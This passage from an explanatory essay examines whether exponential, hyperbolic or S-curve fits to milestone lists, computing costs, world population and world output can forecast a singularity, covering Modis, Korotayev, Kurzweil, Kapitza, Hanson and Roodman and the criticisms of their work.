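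Modis also inferred from the curve's symmetry that the universe will end roughly 15 billion years from now, since the rise to the midpoint took about 15 billion years. But all 27 of his data points lie on the rising side, so they provide no evidence that the falling side mirrors it.

### Korotayev's re-analysis

Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same milestones directly in calendar time. He used the list as Kurzweil had printed it, which leaves out the big bang, and divided one year by each interval to get a rate in milestones per year. Then he searched for the end date that gave the best fit. With t as the calendar year, the result was

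rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)

The fit accounts for 99.9% of the variation, and the constant is close to the 1.89 that follows from Modis's shrinking intervals. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around AD 29.

Korotayev pointed out that Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential when it is hyperbolic. On Korotayev's curve, the pace of change doubles each time half of the remaining time to 2029 passes, not every decade as Kurzweil claims. Starting from 1829, the pace took a century to double, and the doubling time is ten years only around 2009.

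Korotayev got almost the same result, 1.886/(2027 − t), from a second list of 20 turning points. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled it without knowing of Modis's work or using any of the same sources. The lists differ a good deal. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Korotayev had doubted both compilers' choices and dates, but the agreement between the two fits persuaded him that they had found something real.

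The close fits are weaker evidence than they look. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) applied the method to events after the big bang, and the formula accounted for 99.9996% of the variation. Korotayev himself judged this too good and identified the reason. When events lie at very different distances from a fixed date, the gap between two neighbours is nearly as large as the farther one's distance from that date. A rate defined as one divided by the gap then has to follow one divided by the distance, whatever the events are.

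Much the same applies to the lists of Modis and Panov. Suppose each milestone is between one third and two thirds as far from the end date as the one before it. The rate multiplied by the distance then lies between 1.5 and 3. Any such list looks like a straight line on a graph that spans eight powers of ten.

The old milestones also can't locate the end date, because moving it by a century makes no visible difference to an event a million years ago. The date depends on the last few intervals, which give different results. With Korotayev's constant, the 50-year interval after the 1900 milestone gives an infinity in 2003, while the 45-year interval after the 1950 milestone gives one in 2042.

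Korotayev interprets the singular date as an inflection point, around which acceleration gives way to a long slowdown, rather than as a real infinity. He believes the slowdown has already begun. His main reason is an analogy with world population, which followed a similar hyperbola until the early 1970s, then departed from it decades before the date at which the formula becomes infinite.

He and Modis therefore reach similar conclusions from different curves. But the hyperbola only gives a date by which growth must have stopped following it. Growth could then slow down, as Korotayev thinks, or continue at a steady high rate, as it would if the growth rate followed an S-curve. The milestones up to 1995 do not distinguish between these outcomes.

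### The forecasts against events

The two fits gave forecasts different enough to test within a couple of decades. In 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for the milestone that the exponential predicted for 2009. In a 2020 update of the original study, he counted three missing milestones, due in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He kept the S-curve's date of about 2033 for the next milestone and suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might come then. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022), he reported seeing none of the five milestones that the exponential predicted by that year, and he reaffirmed the S-curve's dates of 2033 and 2078. The missing milestones count against the exponential as he had fitted it, although Modis both judged whether milestones had occurred and made the rival forecast.

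The 2022 paper adds a physical reason to expect a peak. In a closed system, entropy (roughly, disorder) only increases, while complexity (how hard the system is to describe) first rises and then falls. Cream resting on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture of the two, but the swirls in between are not. Modis therefore treats complexity as the rate at which entropy grows. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell curve. This makes a peak plausible, but its date still has to be estimated from the milestones. The argument is also about closed systems, whereas Modis acknowledges that his milestones describe an open one.

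A year later, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) changed the list to count AI as a milestone in its own right and expected the next one around 2052. The full study, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), appeared in the journal *Complexity*. It covers only human history, from the control of fire 700,000 years ago to AI, which Modis dates to 2023. He gathered 128 events from three of the old lists, a list of 25 that he obtained from ChatGPT and edited, and suggestions by four scientists, then merged them into 14 milestones.

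Modis notes that AI came ten years earlier than he had forecast. It arrived 28 years after the Internet milestone, whereas the S-curve had implied about 38 years and the exponential about 13. The S-curve was closer, with an error of 10 years against 15. But 28 years is the shortest interval in the series, so by Modis's own measure, change was still accelerating three decades after the date he had given for its peak. The S-curve's 38 years would also have been the shortest interval, but by a smaller margin.

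### A peak that moves with the data

Modis refitted the bell-shaped curve and found its peak at milestone 13.75, or at 13.71 when he used only the 56 events that appeared at least twice in his sources. Milestone 13 is the Internet in 1995 and milestone 14 is AI in 2023, so both peaks fall in the mid-2010s.

| Modis's study | Latest milestone counted | Fitted peak | Next two milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
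| 2002 | Internet and genome (1995) | about 1990 | 2038, 2083 |
| 2012 | Internet and genome (1995) | mid-1990s | 2033, 2078 |
| 2022 | Internet and genome (1995) | about 1990 | 2033, 2078 |
| 2025 | AI (2023) | mid-2010s | 2050–2052, 2085–2092 |
| 2026 | AI (2023) | mid-2010s | about 2050, none given |

Adding 28 years to the record moved the peak by about 25 years, and in both versions it falls just before the last milestone. The ceiling, M, also rose 41%, from 0.1375 to 0.1945. The two values are comparable because both studies in effect measure change as one divided by the interval in years.

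Modis considers the new results largely compatible with the old ones, and the width of the bell stayed the same. But he also reports that everything before the Renaissance follows a pure exponential and hardly affects the fit. The position of the peak therefore depends on the last six milestones, which provide five intervals for fitting a curve with three parameters. The 2025 paper reports that the bell-shaped curve fits very well (R² = 0.985) but gives no exponential fit for comparison.

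Whether the peak has passed depends on a difference of a year or two in when the next milestone arrives. In 2023 Modis wrote that AI would add somewhat less change than the Internet, and in 2025 that it would add slightly more. His formula calculates AI's contribution from the time until the next milestone. If that milestone comes in 2052, after 29 years, AI will have added less change than the Internet did in its 28 years, but if it comes in 2050, AI will have added more.

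The 2025 paper also links the peak in complexity to population growth. The number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997. Modis puts this about 25 years before the peak in complexity, roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and contribute. He says this is not proof. The link also requires people to keep doing most of the innovating, whereas the models of Solomonoff and Moravec assume that machines will take over that work.

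*The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) repeats the fit to the 56 events with the same numbers. It puts AI at the top of the curve and describes the cluster expected around 2050 as "the onset of diminishing returns". Modis is more cautious here than in 2002, now calling the milestones a rough guide rather than a precise measure and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

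Someone who prefers the exponential could revise it in the same way. If AI closed a 28-year interval and each later interval is again 0.47 times the one before, the next milestone is due in about 2036, and the date when the trend reaches infinity moves from 2020 to about 2048. That is close to Kurzweil's 2045 by coincidence, since he derived his date from the price of computing. The revised exponential and Modis's latest S-curve place the next milestone about 15 years apart, so it should be clearer by the late 2030s which fits better, provided that people can agree on what counts as a milestone.

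## When an S-curve restates the exponential and when it does not

Defenders of a trend line often reply that an S-curve only relabels the exponential. How far this is true depends on whether the S-curve describes the whole trend or one technology within it. Modis drew one S-curve through all his milestones. Kurzweil joins many S-curves into a chain, with each new technology taking over from an exhausted one, and concludes that the chain as a whole stays exponential.

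### One S-curve through the same points

An exponential is a logistic curve with its ceiling removed. Dividing the top and bottom of the logistic solution by K gives

x = 1 / [1/K + (1 − 1/K)e⁻ʳᵗ]

As K grows, 1/K approaches zero and x approaches eʳᵗ. Both formulas have a starting level and a growth rate, and the logistic adds only K. Anyone who fits both to the same points therefore accepts all the assumptions used to construct those points, and with cosmic milestones there are a lot of them.

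Both fits rest on Modis's assumption that all milestones are equally important, which lets him calculate change from the intervals alone. Yet in his 2025 study, some bins of the timeline hold a single entry, while one merged milestone stands for 19, including the First World War. In the 2002 fits, the S-curve clearly beat the exponential at only one interval, the 45 years after 1950, which the exponential put at 29. Nobody can measure importance precisely enough to rule out that DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy together were 1.55 times as important as an average milestone. If they were, they would have brought as much change as the exponential requires, and the S-curve's advantage would disappear.

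It is also doubtful that intervals measure change at all. Kurzweil objected that complexity has sometimes fallen while the intervals went on shrinking, as after mass extinctions. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) answered that by the next milestone the world was always more complex than before the catastrophe. Even if so, halving the interval need not double the change. The dates are also partly a matter of judgement. In the 2025 study, they mark when society began to feel an event's impact, which can differ by years from when the event happened. A difference of a few years matters for intervals of 28 or 45 years, though hardly for events as old as the control of fire.

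Both curves also assume that a single law connects the origin of galaxies, the evolution of mammals and the invention of the Internet. Modis found it remarkable that one pattern should fit such different processes, but the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier was suspicious. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2001), he complained that Kurzweil's graph ran from the Cambrian explosion to modern technology "as if these were all of a kind". Modis's later list is limited to human history, but it still groups fire, farming, printing and AI together.

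Lanier mainly asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fit the curve he wanted. To show how easy this is, he argued that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. An optimist in the 1960s could have plotted the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the movements that followed, and predicted a singularity of moral progress in about 1969.

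Pooling many lists guards against this only if the compilers worked independently. Modis pointed out in 2006 that one of Kurzweil's fifteen sources was the average of thirteen of the others. For the 2025 study, Modis wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Four scientists contributed, two of them laureates, but each saw a list of milestones first and suggested only one or two additions.

### What fading memory could produce

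Lists of milestones may also contain too many recent events, because people remember them better than distant ones. Modis raised this possibility in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, playing devil's advocate against his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison, or anyone in a thousand years, would agree. He wrote that better memory of recent events would be enough on its own to explain the exponential pattern.

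A simple calculation supports his claim. Suppose that equally important events have always happened at a steady rate, and that the chance of someone compiling a list including an event is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 1,000 to 2,000 years ago contains ten times as many events as the period from 100 to 200 years ago, but each is a tenth as likely to be listed. Every doubling of age therefore contributes the same number of listed events. If that number is one, each interval between listed events is half as long as the one before it, so the list shows acceleration even though the events happened at a steady rate. This ratio of 0.5 is close to the 0.47 in Modis's exponential fit.

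In this case, the apparent singularity falls on whatever date the compiler is writing. Kevin Kelly made a similar point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's milestone plot to the present and found the singularity there, and Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin would have found one in 1800 if he had drawn the same graph then. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that a line can't be extended this way on a logarithmic time axis, and that the plots were only meant to show acceleration. His reply rules out Drum's extension, but if fading memory produced the pattern, the plots don't show acceleration either.

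Fading memory can't fully explain why milestones crowd toward the present. People 100,000 years ago really did lack farming and writing, and measured quantities such as computing per dollar don't depend on what anyone remembers. But fading memory undermines both milestone fits equally. The S-curve is fitted to the same crowded points as the exponential, and its peak depends on the last few intervals, where people disagree most about what counts as a milestone.

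The defenders' reply is largely correct for milestone lists, but it doesn't help their case, because points too poor to support a logistic curve are also too poor to support an exponential. Modis had conceded this by 2006, when he wrote that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously".

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) accepts the S-curve objection for each technology but rejects it for technology as a whole. He calls a technical approach, such as shrinking transistors on a flat chip, a "paradigm". He argues that as a paradigm's limits become apparent, pressure to replace it grows and research money follows. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain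 the vacuum, and by then transistors were ready.

He expected Moore's law, the fifth paradigm, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to come next. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he said there were at least twenty candidates to replace Moore's law, though he thought it hard to predict which would succeed it.

Kurzweil concedes that growth will eventually level off, but in 2001 he thought physical limits would not become an issue in the 21st century, only within a couple of centuries. His 2005 book places those limits after the transformation he predicts. So the dispute is about whether growth will pass the threshold before it levels off.

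A short derivation shows what the chain assumes. Let technology number n have a ceiling of aⁿ, and let it reach half that ceiling at time nτ. Each ceiling is then a times as high as the one before, and a new technology matures every τ years. With s for the steepness of each logistic curve, the total is

L(t) = Σ aⁿ / (1 + e^(−s(t − nτ)))

After τ years, every technology has reached the stage that its predecessor was at, but with a ceiling a times as high. Therefore

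L(t + τ) = a·L(t)

A quantity that multiplies by a every τ years grows exponentially, apart from a ripple as each technology speeds up and slows down. Its average growth rate is

r = ln(a)/τ

The sum is finite only if s is greater than r, so each technology must at first improve faster than the chain as a whole. Strictly, the chain must also have no beginning or end, but the middle of a long chain behaves nearly the same way. The result also holds if new technologies replace old ones instead of adding to them.

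Particle accelerators are a good example. *Big and Small*, a 2010 paper, describes the Livingston curve, a graph of accelerator energies from 1930 onward. Each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it hit a ceiling, and then a new type took over. The paper puts the overall increase at a factor of 10¹⁰ in 60 years, which is a continuously compounded growth rate of 38% a year, or a doubling every 1.8 years. If a new type had arrived every ten years, each would have needed a ceiling about 46 times as high as the last.

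Assuming that a and τ stay constant therefore means assuming exponential growth. The chain explains how exponential growth could continue beyond each technology that contributes to it, but it gives no separate reason to expect the growth to continue. The evidence has to come from the record of past replacements or from knowledge of the next one. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites many studies in which the performance of individual technologies improved at a constant yearly rate over the long term, with different rates in different fields. This supports a constant ln(a)/τ in the past, but it doesn't guarantee that another technology will arrive on time.

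### When the steps change

The chain's growth changes completely if a or τ does:

| Ceilings and arrival times | Growth of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| a and τ both constant | Exponential, at rate ln(a)/τ |
| a constant, each gap a fixed fraction of the one before | Hyperbolic, infinite at a finite date |
| a constant, gaps halve every ten calendar years | Faster than exponential, but finite at every date |
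| τ constant, each technology adds the same amount | A straight line |
| τ constant, ln(a) halves with each technology | Levels off at a ceiling |
| No next technology | Levels off at the ceiling of the last one |

Suppose that each technology is ten times as good as the one before, and that the gaps between them last 20 years, then 10, then 5 and so on. Infinitely many technologies then fit into 40 years, and the chain follows a hyperbola with b = ln 2/ln 10, or about 0.3. Kurzweil makes a weaker claim in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) and in his books, that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles roughly every decade. The gaps then halve every decade instead of at every step, so the growth rate keeps doubling but never becomes infinite. A minimum time for each replacement would cap the growth rate, as Ord's generation time does.

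A chain can also level off without running out of new technologies. If the first replacement is 10 times as good, the next 3.2 times and the next 1.8 times, with ln(a) halving at each step, the ceilings approach 100 times the first but never exceed it. If every technology instead adds the same amount, a falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.33 and on toward 1. The total still grows without limit, but its growth rate falls toward zero. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires both that people keep inventing new technologies and that a doesn't shrink toward 1.

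Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a chain of this kind to the history of AI, modeling its ups and downs as successive waves of logistic growth. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems each year from 1950 to 2023. In their fit, the current wave grew fastest around 2024. They expect deep learning to decline around 2035 to 2040 if no fundamental innovation emerges, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

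The conclusion depends entirely on whether another wave follows. In the fitted data, a new wave followed both earlier slowdowns. One more logistic curve would change the forecast, but the data on past waves can't be used to predict its date or height. The data also count systems, so a far more capable system adds no more to the total than any other.

### Modis's envelope

Modis has a more ambitious answer to Kurzweil. He argues that the curve that outlines a whole chain, its envelope, is itself an S-curve. Two of his examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four phases over three centuries, and the growth of the Italian railways, which came in three waves. He then split a large logistic curve into smaller ones. In this construction, the steps become taller and longer up to the middle of the envelope, then shorter and briefer. Modis used it to estimate how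 close a technology is to exhaustion from the life cycles of its products:

| Life cycle as a share of the longest | Share of the ceiling reached, before the midpoint | Share of the ceiling reached, after the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 0.30 | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| 0.41 | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.70 | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

He imagines a labourer who loads a manufacturer's computers onto trucks and notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to. The labourer can deduce that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

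But *Fractal aspects of natural growth*, the 1994 paper in which Modis first published these figures, starts with a logistic curve, which already has a ceiling, and breaks it into smaller ones. Any series of life cycles compared with the result will therefore appear to be heading for saturation. Life cycles also get shorter in Kurzweil's chain, because each paradigm arrives sooner than the last. The same labourer could equally conclude that progress had become three times as fast. Deciding between the two readings would require measuring how much better each product is than the one before, because the improvements shrink past the middle of Modis's envelope but grow in Kurzweil's chain.

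The life-cycle figures also conflict with Modis's own milestone curve. In the table, steps last longest at the midpoint, but in the milestone fit the intervals are shortest there. The interval after the 1950 milestone was 45 years, a seventh of the 316 years that followed the printing press. If life cycles had shortened by that ratio, change would be more than 97% of the way to its ceiling, but the milestone fit puts it near the halfway mark. A defender could answer that milestones and products are different kinds of step, but the method would then need a rule for deciding which series it covers.

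Modis applied the table to Microsoft's Windows, measuring each version's life cycle by the time until the next release. Windows XP had the longest life cycle up to 2012. Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 would last 53% as long if Windows 8 came out in 2012, as it did. He concluded that Windows technology would then be between 69% and 80% exhausted, and expected its growth to end by the late 2020s. But life cycles did not keep shortening. Windows 10 appeared in 2015 and Windows 11 only in 2021, a gap of six years, compared with just over five for XP.

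With Windows 10 as the longest-lived version, the three-year life cycle of Windows 7 falls before the midpoint, and by the same table the technology was only 20% to 31% exhausted in 2012. To use the table, a forecaster has to know which life cycle will be the longest, which nobody can know until the series is over.

### Computing hardware and the airspeed record

Computing is the case that suits Kurzweil best. For his 2001 essay he plotted 49 calculators and computers by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by the time he wrote. He attributed the acceleration partly to spending on computing, which was itself growing exponentially, and matched the data with this formula:

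calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Extended forward, it gives an increase of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about twenty times the 11,200-fold increase in his 2024 sequel.

Modis had warned in 2006 against trusting that acceleration. He treated computing per dollar, which is performance divided by price, as the ratio of a rising logistic curve to a falling one. If performance grows steadily and prices begin to drop later, the ratio grows faster for a while, then slows again when either curve flattens.

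Modis's own forecast for hardware did worse. In 2012 he accepted Gordon Moore's estimate that chips had about three generations left, and he drew an S-curve that reached its ceiling by the late 2020s. Three doublings would multiply the number of transistors on a microprocessor by eight at most. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, so the ceiling was no more than about 25 billion. Apple's M1 Max of 2021 has 57 billion. Doubling every two years from Poulson would have given about 70 billion, so the exponential was much closer.

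However, carbon nanotubes did not become the next step when Kurzweil expected. The growth he reported in 2024 came from silicon chips, which engineers had made denser and better suited to doing many calculations at once. In this case, the envelope was easier to predict than the technologies that produced it.

The airspeed record also rose through a series of technologies, but the series ended. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay, describes three or four generations, including propellers and turbojets. Each earlier generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Ramjets, the last generation, reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor. A forecaster who had watched several replacements succeed might well have expected another.

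In a reply to Lanier, Kurzweil accepted that transportation was "resting at the top of an S-curve" and said that communication technology now met many of the needs that travel used to serve. He expected new transport paradigms eventually, but limited his claim about exponential growth to the processing and movement of information.

Modis expects falling demand to stop the chain in computing too. He thinks computing power will end up at least 25 orders of magnitude below Kurzweil's highest forecasts, mostly because people will stop wanting more of it, just as they no longer ask for thinner pocket calculators. Lanier gives the example of dinosaurs, which grew larger and larger in an evolutionary arms race until the race ended and other kinds of competition replaced it. Evolution continued, but growth in size did not resume. A chain may likewise fail when innovation continues but shifts to another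 quantity.

### What an S-curve forecast has to commit to

These cases suggest that replacing an exponential with an S-curve adds something only if the forecaster commits to a ceiling or to when the next step in the chain will fail. Saying that the trend will level off eventually is not enough, because Kurzweil accepts this and still predicts a singularity in 2045.

Alexander describes how someone could have made a useful commitment about airspeed. A good engineer could have worked out where ramjets would top out, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the technology after them. Together they would have had a level and a reason for growth to stop there. Jin and colleagues leave the second part open, because they don't argue that no new wave of AI will come. Modis's transistor forecast does pass the test, which is why it could be shown to be wrong.

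The same demand applies to people who extend the exponential. Kurzweil wrote in 2006 that extending a trend is valid only after checking that the paradigms it needs are available and won't saturate. He named candidates for computing, even if they were the wrong ones. Someone who says only that innovation will produce the next paradigm assumes that a and τ stay constant, and has no more evidence for the next step than a critic who draws the curve flattening.

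## World population and output

World population is the clearest case of a measured trend that headed for infinity and then bent. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a formula in the journal *Science* that put infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

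N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact date, a Friday the 13th, was probably a joke.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot considered the logistic curve and rejected it. The curve works well for fruit flies in a milk bottle, because each extra fly makes life harder for the rest. But they argued that people communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may cope better with nature than a small one. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, which makes growth hyperbolic, with b very close to 1.

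The formula can be checked against mid-1990, which is 36.37 years before the date when its predicted population becomes infinite. Raising 36.37 to the power 0.99 gives 35.1, and dividing 179 billion by 35.1 gives 5.10 billion people. The United Nations (UN) estimate was 5.29 billion, so a forecast made thirty years earlier was less than 4% too low. The table extends the comparison and adds a curve that levels off, by the Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza.

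| Middle of year | Von Foerster's formula (billions) | Kapitza's curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.9 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population was higher than the doomsday formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that it was still higher at the halfway point in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it fell below the prediction from about 1993.

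The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at over 2% a year in 1963 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), and it had dropped below 1% by 2020. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left, which was only 1.6% in 1963 and rose every year after that. The real rate fell below the formula's in about 1975. Population was by then so far above the formula's figure that the formula took nearly two more decades to exceed it, so the break appeared in the total thirty years after the growth rate peaked.

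When the date arrived, the world had about 8.3 billion people. Statistics Times' *World population*, which uses UN projections, gives that figure for July 2026, with growth of 0.83% a year. Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children, not because of famine or lack of space. A German demographer explains in Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* that the world average fell from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2.

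### Kapitza's levelling curve

Kapitza kept the hyperbola for the past and changed only how it ends. If N = C/(T − t), with T as the date of infinity, population increases each year by C/(T − t)². This becomes infinite when t reaches T. Kapitza prevented that by adding the square of a constant h, which he interpreted as a characteristic span of human life:

N′ = C / [(T − t)² + h²]

The solution is an S-curve:

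N = (C/h) · arccot[(T − t)/h]

The arccot term rises from 0 to π as t increases, so population approaches a ceiling of πC/h. In a version of the model published in 1996, Kapitza's preferred fit had C = 186 billion, T = 2007 and h = 42 years, which puts the ceiling at about 14 billion. Kapitza had earlier put it at 15 billion in *A mathematical model for global population growth* (1992).

Replacing the trend line with an S-curve changed the conclusion completely. Instead of becoming infinite in 2027, population passes an inflection point in 2007 and would reach 90% of its ceiling in about 2135. The slowdown depends on the date, whereas in a logistic curve it depends on the number of people. Kapitza drew the unusual conclusion that growth ends because of internal dynamics rather than a shortage of resources.

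Kapitza's curve did far better than the hyperbola it replaced, with an error of about 7% in 2026, but it also used three more decades of data, including the start of the slowdown. Kapitza noted that h depends mainly on recent figures. He tried values from 25 to 55 years, which gave population ceilings from 25 billion down to 10 billion.

The fit to total population also hid a large error in the growth rate. In the preferred version, the rate peaks at 1.7% in 1989, whereas the actual rate peaked 26 years earlier at about 2.3%. Demographers also do not now expect a plateau. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* reports that the UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a decline, and the Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. Kapitza was right to expect growth to slow, but both his ceiling and the plateau he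 predicted look unlikely to hold.

### Hanson's growth modes

Population is an imperfect measure of what people can do, especially since families began having fewer children as they got richer. World output, the value of all goods and services produced in a year, also reflects gains in income per person. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so estimates of early output are mostly population estimates multiplied by a low, nearly constant income. Output growth also sped up on these estimates. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy.

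*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. The best-fitting hyperbola became infinite in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. A combination of three exponential modes had an error of 1.7%. The modes were hunting, farming and industry, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively.

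Hanson combined an old mode x and a new mode y with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace each other:

output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The higher *a* is, the sharper the transition. For farming, *a* was 2.4, which Hanson attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land and labour. For industry it was only 0.094, because industry and farming helped each other to grow.

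It takes one step to get the growth rate during a transition. Let the old mode grow at rate g₁ and the new one at g₂, and let the two be equal at date t₀. Then

growth rate = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) / [1 + e^(−a(g₂ − g₁)(t − t₀))]

In Hanson's model, the growth rate during each transition follows an S-curve (a logistic curve) that rises from g₁ and levels off at g₂. The model therefore predicts faster growth instead of a plateau in output.

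With Hanson's parameters, the growth rate took about 2,400 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the way to its new level in the transition to farming, and takes about 430 years in the transition to industry. He dates the midpoint of the industrial transition to 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% that year, on its way to 11% without any new growth mode. The formula gives a 2.7-fold increase in output between 2000 and 2019, but actual output only doubled.

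Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would speed up growth by a factor similar to those of earlier transitions. The farming economy doubled about 240 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy doubled about 150 times as fast as the farming economy. He also included an earlier transition, from the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, to human hunting, which doubled about 150 times as fast. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. If the new mode combined with industry as gradually as industry did with farming, most of the rise in the growth rate would take about three years.

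Three ratios are a small sample, and one of them compares brain sizes with economic output. Hanson's dates for the next growth mode vary more than his estimates of its speed. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120. He also refitted the model using only data up to 1900. The industrial doubling time barely changed, at 6.4 years, but the model gave a 22-fold increase in output over the twentieth century instead of the actual 37-fold. This was mainly because it put the transition forty years later. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected a new mode within a century or so, with the economy doubling every month or faster.

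Hanson expects growth to reach a ceiling eventually, but he expects an enormous acceleration first. Even a slow new growth mode, doubling every two years, would complete twenty doublings in forty years, and he thinks it very likely that growth would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

### Roodman's random-process model

A hyperbola can also fit output if the model includes random shocks. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled output from 10,000 BC to 2019 as hyperbolic growth with continual random shocks. A shock such as a plague or a lucky invention changes the level of output, which changes how fast the economy grows afterwards. The shocks differ between simulations, so growth explodes by 3000 BC in one and has not exploded by AD 5000 in others.

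Roodman estimated b at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. Starting from the output of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plainer account of the work, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. Under the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. This figure assumes that the model is right and will stay right, which is disputed.

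Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to his model would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. He does not believe output will actually become infinite, because real inventions, like Ord's rounds of improvement, take time. He treats the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and might grow explosively or collapse. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that growth depletes, output soared and then crashed.

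Roodman's model fits the full series well, with most of the actual figures falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its simulated histories. It failed a second test, in which he fitted it only to the data before each date and used it to predict the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. Independent random shocks would rarely produce such runs. The first run suggests that the industrial revolution was a break with the past, as in Hanson's model.

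Recent growth has fallen well short of the hyperbolic trend. Without shocks, a hyperbola with b = 0.55 grows at a rate of 1/(0.55 × years left until the singularity). With 28 years left in 2019, that is about 6.5% a year, but actual growth had averaged about 3.7% since 2000. Hanson's and Roodman's models, which both allow for much faster growth in the future, have both overestimated recent growth.

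### How far the early data can be trusted

Both models depend on estimates of ancient output, which nobody measured. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked for the source of some of these estimates, which the economist Michael Kremer used in an influential 1993 test of hyperbolic growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Asterisk's *GDP* similarly criticizes estimates of early output, some of which rest on four or five surviving data points for every few centuries.

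Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence, such as the radiocarbon dates some researchers use to track the size of ancient populations, and found it weakly at odds with steady acceleration. When he fitted Kremer's population figures up to 1700, b lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes plain exponential growth. He concluded that growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this was part of an older hyperbolic trend. A single step up from one range of growth rates to another explains the evidence at least as well.

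In a reply below the post, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He calculated that if population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. It clearly did not grow that much, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled, the factor falls to about 60, which is close to the highest estimates of actual growth over those 10,000 years, and the acceleration disappears.

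Christiano still thought that this removed only one piece of evidence for acceleration. Growth also sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and he found that three exponentials fit that period terribly. Hanson's model has more parameters than Roodman's, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Christiano suspected that people take separate growth modes seriously mainly because historians describe the past as a series of revolutions, and he thought those accounts were no more reliable than the population figures.

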